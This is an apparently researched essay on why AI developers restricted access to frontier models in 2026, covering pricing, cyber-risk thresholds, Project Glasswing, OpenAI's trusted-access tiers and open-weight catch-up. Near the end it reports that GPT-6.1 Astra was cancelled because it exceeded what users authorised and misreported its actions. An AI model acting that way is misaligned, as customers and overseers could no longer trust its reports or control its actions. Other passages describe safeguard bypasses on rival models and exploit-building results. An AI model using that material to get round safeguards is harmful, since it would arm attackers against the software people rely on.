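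A hidden limit is harder to evade than a visible one, because a rival who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or try another model. But honest customers who got a poor answer from Fable would no longer know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, and that doubt would affect many more people than the limit did. Anthropic soon changed the policy so that Fable would pass restricted requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the customer. Stratechery argues that the episode had already shown Anthropic was able and willing to alter its products silently to get its way.

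Visible limits also affect people who aren't building rival models. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one person wrote that Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had no access to a version of Fable without its limits on AI research. Another, from the independent evaluator METR, wrote that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well AI can do such research.

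### Charging more for being first

Publishers sell a new book in hardback before the paperback, so that impatient readers pay more. A developer could likewise sell a new model at a high price to a few customers and offer it to everyone else later. This makes more money if the early customers spend more during the wait than the developer loses by delaying the wider release.

For a model that would earn $5 billion over its life, a twelve-week delay costs about $1.95 billion. To make up for that, 150 early customers would each have to spend $13 million in those twelve weeks. At Mythos 5.2's current prices, that would pay for about 217,000 of the long $60 coding jobs from the earlier example. A large software company might spend that much, but 150 organisations probably would not, unless the new model could do something that no other model could.

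Some buyers would pay extra to keep a model away from their competitors. A trading firm with better forecasts makes its money from traders with worse ones, so it might pay $300 million to be the only user but only $20 million if nine other firms had the same model. The developer would earn $300 million from one customer or $200 million from ten. Charging a high price isn't enough to earn the larger amount, because the firm is paying for a promise about who else gets access. A hospital that uses a model to read scans, by contrast, benefits just as much when other hospitals have it, so the developer would earn more by selling to all of them.

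Customers pay a premium for the newest abilities. One customer, writing in Second Thoughts, pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each, and reports that some engineers spend hundreds of dollars a day on coding agents. He expects the abilities he buys for $200 to cost $20 within a year, but he also expects to spend more by then because he will want whatever is newest.

Rivals limit how much a developer can charge for restricted access. Customers will pay extra for a model only up to what its advantage over the next best one is worth to them, and Todd thinks competition from open models usually keeps prices below what AI is worth to its users. If the leading developers' models are about equally good and appear only a week or so apart, as they often have on OpenRouter, a developer that plans to charge a premium for twelve weeks may be able to do so for only one or two.

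Another problem with limiting access is that customers may wait. A company that expects general release in three months may keep using an older model until then. Companies denied access may also resent it. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Leicht writes, security startups, consultants and allied governments looked for their names among the partners and found only a limited selection of American corporations. A rival offering a slightly weaker model to everyone would have found it easy to sell to them.

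### Keeping the model for research

A developer can sell a new model while its own staff use it to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, which helps them build the next one. Keeping the model internal therefore makes commercial sense only if selling it would take computing power away from the developer's research or help rivals with theirs.

Let W be the value of having the next model one week further ahead of its rivals. If keeping the present model internal brings the next one forward by a weeks and sets rivals back by b weeks, and S is the profit from the lost sales, the developer earns more by keeping it when

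W × (a + b) > S.

In a fast-growing market, a week's delay costs a developer about 4% of a model's lifetime income, so a week's lead should be worth roughly the same. If the developer expects its next model to earn $20 billion, the value of a week's lead, W, is about $0.8 billion. Suppose keeping the present model internal speeds up the developer's next model by two weeks and delays its rivals by three. That five-week lead is worth $4 billion. Suppose also that the present model would have earned $5 billion if released, but a third of that money will come in anyway from customers who stay with an older model. The income lost by not releasing it, S, is then about $3.3 billion, so the developer would make more money by keeping the model internal.

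Suppose the developer can sell the model with limits like Fable's, which stop rivals from using it for research and barely reduce sales. Rivals then lose three weeks whether the developer sells the model or keeps it internal. Keeping it internal adds only the two weeks of faster research, worth $1.6 billion, which is no longer enough to make it more profitable than selling. So the argument for internal-only use depends mainly on how much it would speed up the developer's own research.

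The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Using a main measure that combines many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

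Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between safety and making models more capable. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it becomes clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released.

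Research and customers compete for the same chips because AI research needs both workers and experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

research speed = √(L × E).

L is how many times faster AI makes the researchers work, and E is how many times more computing they have for experiments. If E stays the same, L must be between four and nine to make research two to three times faster. Cotra thinks L may now be about ten, because researchers have used up the easier ideas, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The AI assistants and the experiments both run on chips.

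The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research could go if it stopped serving customers. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and, by Kahn's figure, $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. Moving all the chips that served customers to research would have increased research computing by about a quarter. Research would have gone about 12% faster if those chips all went to experiments, and 25% faster if they increased experiments and the work of AI assistants equally.

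Over half a year, that is a gain of three to six and a half weeks, worth between $2.5 billion and $5.2 billion at the value of W above. To get it, Anthropic would have given up most of $16.28 billion in revenue. Keeping only the newest model internal would sacrifice less revenue but free fewer chips, because customers would keep using the older models. Anthropic also doubled its pace while selling to customers, so the doubling doesn't show that a developer has to stop selling to benefit from its own models.

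This could change if AI becomes able to do research with little human help. A chip in the developer's own data centre would then be worth much more, and a short lead might grow into a long one. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that developers will probably not offer superhuman AI researchers widely until they have built AI that far surpasses people. As of October 2026, AI still needed substantial human help with research. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny.

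Denying a model to rivals can already matter. Second Thoughts reported that in the spring of 2026, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch. At the time, only Anthropic's engineers could use its Mythos model for general programming, because outside partners had access only for security work.

### Could a developer stop selling its best models?

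In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Staff were discussing whether to use future frontier models only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

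The employees' reasons had little to do with profit. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety, so they evidently thought releasing the models was the profitable choice. The debate is a sign of how worried the staff are, not evidence that a company earns more by keeping its models to itself.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. An internal model may work on the developer's own code and computers and help build its successor. It can also harm outsiders, as in July, when unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The public may also learn late what a company's models can do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low,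 but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A developer that stopped selling would also have to find money elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to owe about $45.8 billion for long-term computing in the year to September 2027. The SpaceX agreements would add about $37 billion a year at full delivery. With no sales, the $131 billion would cover these computing bills for roughly nineteen months, not counting salaries. Anthropic could therefore afford to keep one model back for quite a while. To do so permanently, it would need investors or a government to replace the revenue from its customers, which Todd notes pays for more computing.

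One compromise is to sell the model's work without selling access to the model. Mills reports that some people favour keeping frontier models inside the companies and offering outsiders products built on them for business, science and mathematics. The developer could charge for a finished proof or a repaired program instead of for tokens, and rivals would see fewer raw answers to copy. Stratechery predicted in June that Anthropic would restrict its API in the name of safety while selling more products directly to users.

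The drawback of limiting access is that the developer has to guess what people want. With an API, thousands of companies try uses the developer never thought of, and the developer earns money from the ones that work. Leicht expects access to narrow anyway, but considers losing this experimentation one of the main economic costs.

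## When is a model dangerous enough that limiting access is rational?

A developer that would earn more by selling to everyone may still limit access because of the harm its model could do. Whether this serves the company's own interest depends on how much of that harm would fall on the company itself. A developer gains by restricting a model for T weeks if

s × D > L − A.

Here D is the expected harm that waiting T weeks avoids, and s is the share of that harm that the developer bears. L is the profit the developer loses by releasing late, and A is the profit it makes from approved users during the wait.

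Suppose a model would bring in $10 billion over its life, half of it profit. In the fastest-growing market of the earlier estimates, releasing eight weeks late costs 16% of lifetime revenue, or $0.8 billion of profit. Sales to approved partners recover $0.2 billion, so the net cost of waiting is $0.6 billion. Suppose also that immediate release adds three percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage. Waiting avoids $1.5 billion of expected harm.

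Society gains that $1.5 billion, minus what customers lose by going without the model for eight weeks. The developer gains only if it bears more than 40% of the harm (0.6 / 1.5). The table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Net cost of waiting | Expected harm avoided | Share the developer must bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 40% |
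| A rival's release halves the harm avoided | $0.6 billion | $0.75 billion | 80% |
| The market grows by only 1.5 log points a year | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 80% |
| Immediate release adds one point of risk, not three | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion | over 100% |
| The attack does $500 billion of damage | $0.6 billion | $15 billion | 4% |

If releasing a model raises the risk of an attack by three percentage points, limiting access is rational only if the developer would lose at least $20 billion in the attack, however large the total damage. That is 40% of $50 billion in damage or 4% of $500 billion, so the lower threshold doesn't require a smaller loss. A company worth $10 billion can't lose $20 billion, so if it cared only about profit, it would release the model.

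The developer can repeat this comparison each week to decide when to stop waiting. In the original example, a week costs it about $75 million. If it bears half of the harm, waiting another week is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $150 million of expected harm, which requires cutting the chance of the attack by at least 0.3 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare attack that precisely, so a real decision rests on much rougher guesses.

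### How a developer comes to bear the harm

Developers depend on some of the same software that their models can attack. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the project's first partners. Anthropic relies on Amazon's cloud for computing power and sales, so it is partly protecting itself when it helps to secure that cloud.

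A developer can also lose customers after an attack, since some businesses would leave if criminals had used its model against them. Fewer would leave if every supplier's model were equally useful to criminals.

Governments may respond to an attack by imposing new rules or stopping sales. New rules would probably apply to every developer, including any that had held a model back. Holding a model back therefore protects a company from these measures only if it makes an attack less likely.

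Liability is the most direct way to make a developer pay for the harm its model causes, but probably the least certain. Victims who sue would usually have to show that the developer was careless and that its model made a difference to the attack. A developer that sells access through an API has records of its customers' requests, which a court could examine. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no such record. Developers that publish weights may therefore pay for the smallest share of the harm their models cause.

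If an attack hit hospitals and banks in many countries, 40% of the losses would be a very large share for one company to bear. A developer would be more likely to wait if it also cared about other people's losses, or if it could find a cheaper way to reduce the danger.

### What makes a head start useful?

Delaying a release helps only if the danger falls during the delay. Anthropic expects this to happen in computer security. It argues that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers will find and fix flaws before they publish their software. In the short run, attackers could gain more, because the old software now in use is full of undiscovered flaws. Giving defenders a strong model first is meant to help protect them during that period.

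Limiting access works only if defenders repair flaws faster than rivals catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the gap between the best closed and open-weight models as preparation time. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every ten weeks, a twenty-week lead lets them repair 75% before attackers have a similar model, while a five-week lead lets them repair only 29%.

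Once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software, and write a correction, called a patch. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the patch. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these steps had become the bottleneck by June. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software were already struggling in April. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, said he was spending hours every day on security reports, many of them very good.

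Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Willison started from a short public notice about a patch to the operating system OpenBSD and soon found the changed line of code. Attackers can do the same and then target machines that have not been patched. To do so, they need an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic tested its models on flaws in the Firefox browser that a newer version had fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Once attackers have a model like Mythos, users therefore have less time to install each patch, and the head start has to be long enough for them to do it.

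The developer also has to identify the defenders. This is fairly easy for operating systems and browsers, which have known makers. For most of its Glasswing partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the strongest security tools, and by June it had chosen about 200.

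Giving more defenders access makes leaks more likely. Suppose each partner has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of at least one leak a month is about 5% with 50 partners and 18% with 200. With a hundred thousand partners, a leak would be almost certain. Anthropic requires new partners to meet security standards before they get access. This lowers the risk from each partner but excludes small organisations that can't meet the standards.

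### Why biology is harder

The case for a temporary restriction is weaker in biology. A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines overnight. Protecting people against a new disease requires developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine, then persuading people to take it. Britain and the United States approved their first fully tested Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was a record. A model that helped someone design a dangerous virus also would not give defenders a list of flaws to repair.

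Leicht suggests that defenders might resolve cybersecurity risks quickly, while biological risks could take "another few weeks". A few weeks seems far too short if defenders need new vaccines or laboratory controls. Leicht also proposes preparing before a model with dangerous biological abilities exists, for example by screening what manufacturers of biological materials produce. If those protections aren't ready, delaying the model by a few months mostly postpones the harm. The developer would do better to block the biological abilities for as long as they remain dangerous and sell the rest of the model.

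### Could weaker models already find the same flaws?

Restricting a model prevents little harm if attackers can do the same things with models they already have. Fort raised this objection in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within days of Anthropic's April announcement. Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws, so it competes with what Anthropic was offering its partners.

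AISLE took two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, cut out the relevant pieces of code and gave them to eight small, cheap models. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let outsiders take complete control of some machines. All eight found it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let outsiders crash a machine, and spotting it required careful reasoning about how computers compare very large numbers. Only one model worked out the whole problem, and another worked out part of it.

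After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code that no longer had it. AISLE then ran six models three times each on the old and the repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If a model raised false alarms this often on ordinary code, a search through 10,000 functions with ten real flaws would produce more than 6,600 of them. The real rate would probably be lower, because repaired code looks much like the flawed version and AISLE's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. Fort responds that a good security system needs other tools to check the model's reports.

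Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much AISLE had helped its models by choosing the code for them. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five models the whole files containing the two flaws, with eight attempts per model and file. None of them correctly identified either flaw. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 got to the right function in seven of its eight attempts, but only after identifying something else as the flaw. When Semgrep supplied just the flawed FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised the main problem every time.

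Fort acknowledged that AISLE's tests did not show that small models could search a large program by themselves. The argument is that a company can build software to do the searching and use cheap models to examine each piece. Semgrep's results partly support this, since its models did better when a conventional program first picked out suspicious code. Attackers could build such a system too, though it takes more skill than asking Mythos to find a flaw.

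Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. AISLE asked its models to describe how they would attack FreeBSD, and several gave plausible plans, but it did not have them build and run an exploit. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, requires working exploits. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result, running any program it chose, on 21 of the flaws. The only other model to achieve this did so on two, with the help of special software.

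According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons made Mythos look ordinary because several of the first tests were so easy that all the best models scored near the maximum. Newer tests such as ExploitBench were hard enough to show a large difference.

The objection is therefore strong for finding flaws but weak for building exploits. When deciding whether to limit access, a developer should count only the harm that the restriction prevents. If other models can already find most flaws, the developer can sell that ability widely and restrict exploit-building. Anthropic did something close to this in 2026 with Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches.

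### How quickly rivals caught up

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. A rival was already close on some measures. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's model was the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end, after Mythos Preview. AISI dates both models to April.

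Open-weight models caught up more slowly at first. In mid-June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which two security companies judged as good as leading American models at finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They compared it with models that anyone could buy, not with Mythos. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task, compared with $15 for Opus 4.6.

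In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 could not use any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run a program of its choice, while the leading models could use an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but the simulated network had no defenders.

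Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Baptista and Chen report that, in Z.ai's own results, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on ExploitBench | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
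| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos 5, for comparison | | 78.0% | Figure cited by Z.ai |

The older Mythos Preview is a fairer comparison for testing Anthropic's prediction, and GLM-5.3 came much closer to matching it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months after the prediction.

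GLM-5.3 is further behind on other measures. Barry combines many security tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and finds it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

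Anthropic was right that others would catch up soon, and its estimate was probably too long for the first of them. But it was predicting when "many" companies would catch up, and by early December only a few had come close. A company planning a head start in 2026 could reasonably have expected about five months before an open model offered much of the same ability, and far less before a closed rival did.

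Those who warned of immediate disaster have less evidence. Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. It is also a reason to lower the estimate of D. But a month is short, and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used. Some attacks may also have failed because of repairs made during the head start.

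### Refusing, verifying and removing

A developer can reduce the danger without holding back the whole model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs to block the ones it fails to refuse. Suppose in the original example these safeguards prevent $1 billion of the $1.5 billion in expected harm, and mistaken refusals drive away 2% of revenue. The developer loses $0.1 billion of profit instead of $0.6 billion, so it needs to bear only 10% of the harm for the safeguards to pay off.

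Safeguards have to be strong to prevent that much harm. In June, Anthropic believed that no developer had yet built strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had reported that simple tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards but got past GLM-5.3's between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic benefits when a competitor's product looks dangerous, but AISI got similar results with other Chinese models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when testers asked again.

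Refusals also hurt defenders, because a request to find the flaw in a program looks much the same whoever sends it. When Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in, American models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it turned to a rival model, GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Verifying users, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their strongest security models, partly solves this problem. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, while it tested the model with approved security partners, and then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough time to find some problems in the model, but not to fix vulnerable software around the world.

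A developer that intends to publish weights can instead try to leave out the dangerous knowledge. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on October 23, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored only 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking.

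Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on hundreds of kinds of tasks. Much of the model's hacking ability probably came from getting better at programming in general, and Moonshot could not remove that programming skill without ruining the product. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview, which it had not specifically trained in security skills.

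The removal does not seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Removing knowledge is also harder to undo than training a model to refuse, since an attacker has to teach the model what it lacks instead of just training it to comply. But security teams lose the same knowledge, and Moonshot can't offer it to approved users, as Anthropic does with Mythos, unless it trains and sells a separate version.

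## What happened when developers limited access in 2026?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. In Anthropic's tests, it was better at programming than any model then on sale. By October, OpenAI had limited its models' strongest security abilities to approved users and cancelled the release of another model.

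### Project Glasswing

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan to let defenders use the model first.

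Besides Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, the launch partners included the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the bank JPMorganChase. Some of them compete with Anthropic or with one another. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own programs and open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

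Anthropic gave partners up to $100 million in credits to cover their initial use. Partners then paid $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote. At those prices, the long coding job from the first section, which costs $60 on Mythos 5.2, would have cost $187.50. If about 50 organisations had shared the credits equally, each would have received up to about $2 million, enough for more than 10,000 such jobs. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

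On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and because the first group had few members from industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations and governments depend on.

Anthropic set no date for ending the restriction. It said it would first develop safeguards to block the most dangerous answers and test them on a less capable Opus model. It could then sell models like Mythos widely.

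### How OpenAI verified users

OpenAI announced a rival programme a week after Glasswing. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's public model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. The company had been verifying security workers since February and now planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

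According to Willison (2026), individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. Access to the strongest tools requires a further application. OpenAI may also limit customers' use of these tools when no records are kept, because it could not check what they were doing.

In May, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the same request is handled differently at each level of access. If an ordinary customer asks for a working attack on a flaw that is already public, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something safer, such as a program that checks for the flaw. For a verified defender, it writes the attack but won't run it against a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it for a smaller group that has passed stricter checks. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models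 also had to protect their accounts with a login method that resists phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords.

OpenAI gave up much less income this way than Anthropic did. GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in late April. OpenAI restricted only the help that GPT-5.5 would refuse to give, whereas Anthropic withheld an entire model, including programming abilities that ordinary customers would have paid for.

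### One model sold in two forms

Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 passed certain requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these included some about computer security, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model through distillation. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the redirected requests would be harmless.

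Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that both versions cost the same. At $10 and $50 per million tokens, the cost of the long coding job fell from $187.50 to $75. That was still twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after saying that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards for a general release, which is awkward for its account. It explained that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Anthropic probably accepted more mistaken refusals so that it could launch earlier, since a safeguard that blocks too much is easier to build than a precise one.

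Orders from the US government interrupted access to both models later in June. Anthropic kept the two forms when access resumed, and later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. It released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Glasswing members moved to one of these levels. Anthropic had begun by choosing its own partners, and within six months it had a system much like OpenAI's.

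### GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled successor

OpenAI restricted access more in September, while preparing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for computer security under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) quotes an OpenAI research executive as saying that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In testing, it combined two previously unknown flaws into one attack.

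OpenAI gave Astra's full security abilities to a few testers who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. It planned to admit more users through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards. Everyone else could buy Astra with those abilities limited. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Astra refused 91.5% of dangerous security requests in one test, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

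OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt harmless work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user might have to review an action before Astra continued, while a task run through the API would stop. A company that runs agents overnight could lose hours of work this way, so the restriction also made Astra less attractive to customers who never wanted the blocked abilities.

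OpenAI released Astra in September, some weeks late. It had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then spent more time on safeguards. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a critical source of revenue, so its verification programme also helps it sell a product.

At the end of that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that run without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether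 it reported its actions accurately.

Limiting access to approved users keeps a capable model away from criminals, but it would not have solved this problem, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is dangerous even when the customer is honest. It could delete a company's files and then report that the job was finished.

OpenAI's commercial interest was also clearer here than with a cyberattack, where most victims may be strangers. The first people harmed by GPT-6.1 Astra would have been OpenAI's customers, who could sue or leave. In terms of the decision rule from the previous section, OpenAI would have borne a larger share of the harm. The company also had less to lose by waiting, since it had just released GPT-6 Astra and could keep selling it.

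Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company with less money, or with an older model to sell, could have decided differently based on the same evaluations.

### How many flaws did Glasswing fix?

Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November, the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the result "a staggering failure".

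The two figures cover different software. The 10,000 are serious flaws, repaired or not, that partners found in their own products. The 217 are repairs to flaws of any severity in open-source projects that Anthropic had searched itself. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the repair never appears in Anthropic's public ledger.

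| What the figure counts | Date in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws partners found in their own software | May 22 | over 10,000 |
| Possible flaws Claude found in open-source software | November 2 | 37,966 |
| Possible open-source flaws that outside security firms reviewed | November 2 | 6,376 |
| Open-source flaws reported to maintainers | November 2 | 5,087 |
| Reported open-source flaws with a released repair | November 2 | 629 |
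| Open-source flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger | November 2 | 217 |

VulnCheck compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings, which gives a repair rate of 0.6%. But nobody had checked most of those findings, and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a dashboard of summary figures, which lists 629 repairs among the 5,087 flaws the company reported, or about 12%. The ledger may show fewer repairs than the dashboard because it reveals a flaw's details only after the period for private repair has ended.

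The trend also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2. But in September, the same VulnCheck researcher noted that the dashboard listed 421 repairs (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By the dashboard's count, maintainers released about 208 more repairs in the next two months.

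Even so, open-source repairs were slow. The dashboard text that Openwall (2026) reproduced in May listed 1,596 reported flaws, and maintainers had repaired 97 of them. Even if all 629 repairs listed in November were for flaws on the May list, about 60% of that list would still have been unrepaired more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates. The example in the previous section assumed faster repairs, with defenders fixing half of the remaining flaws every ten weeks.

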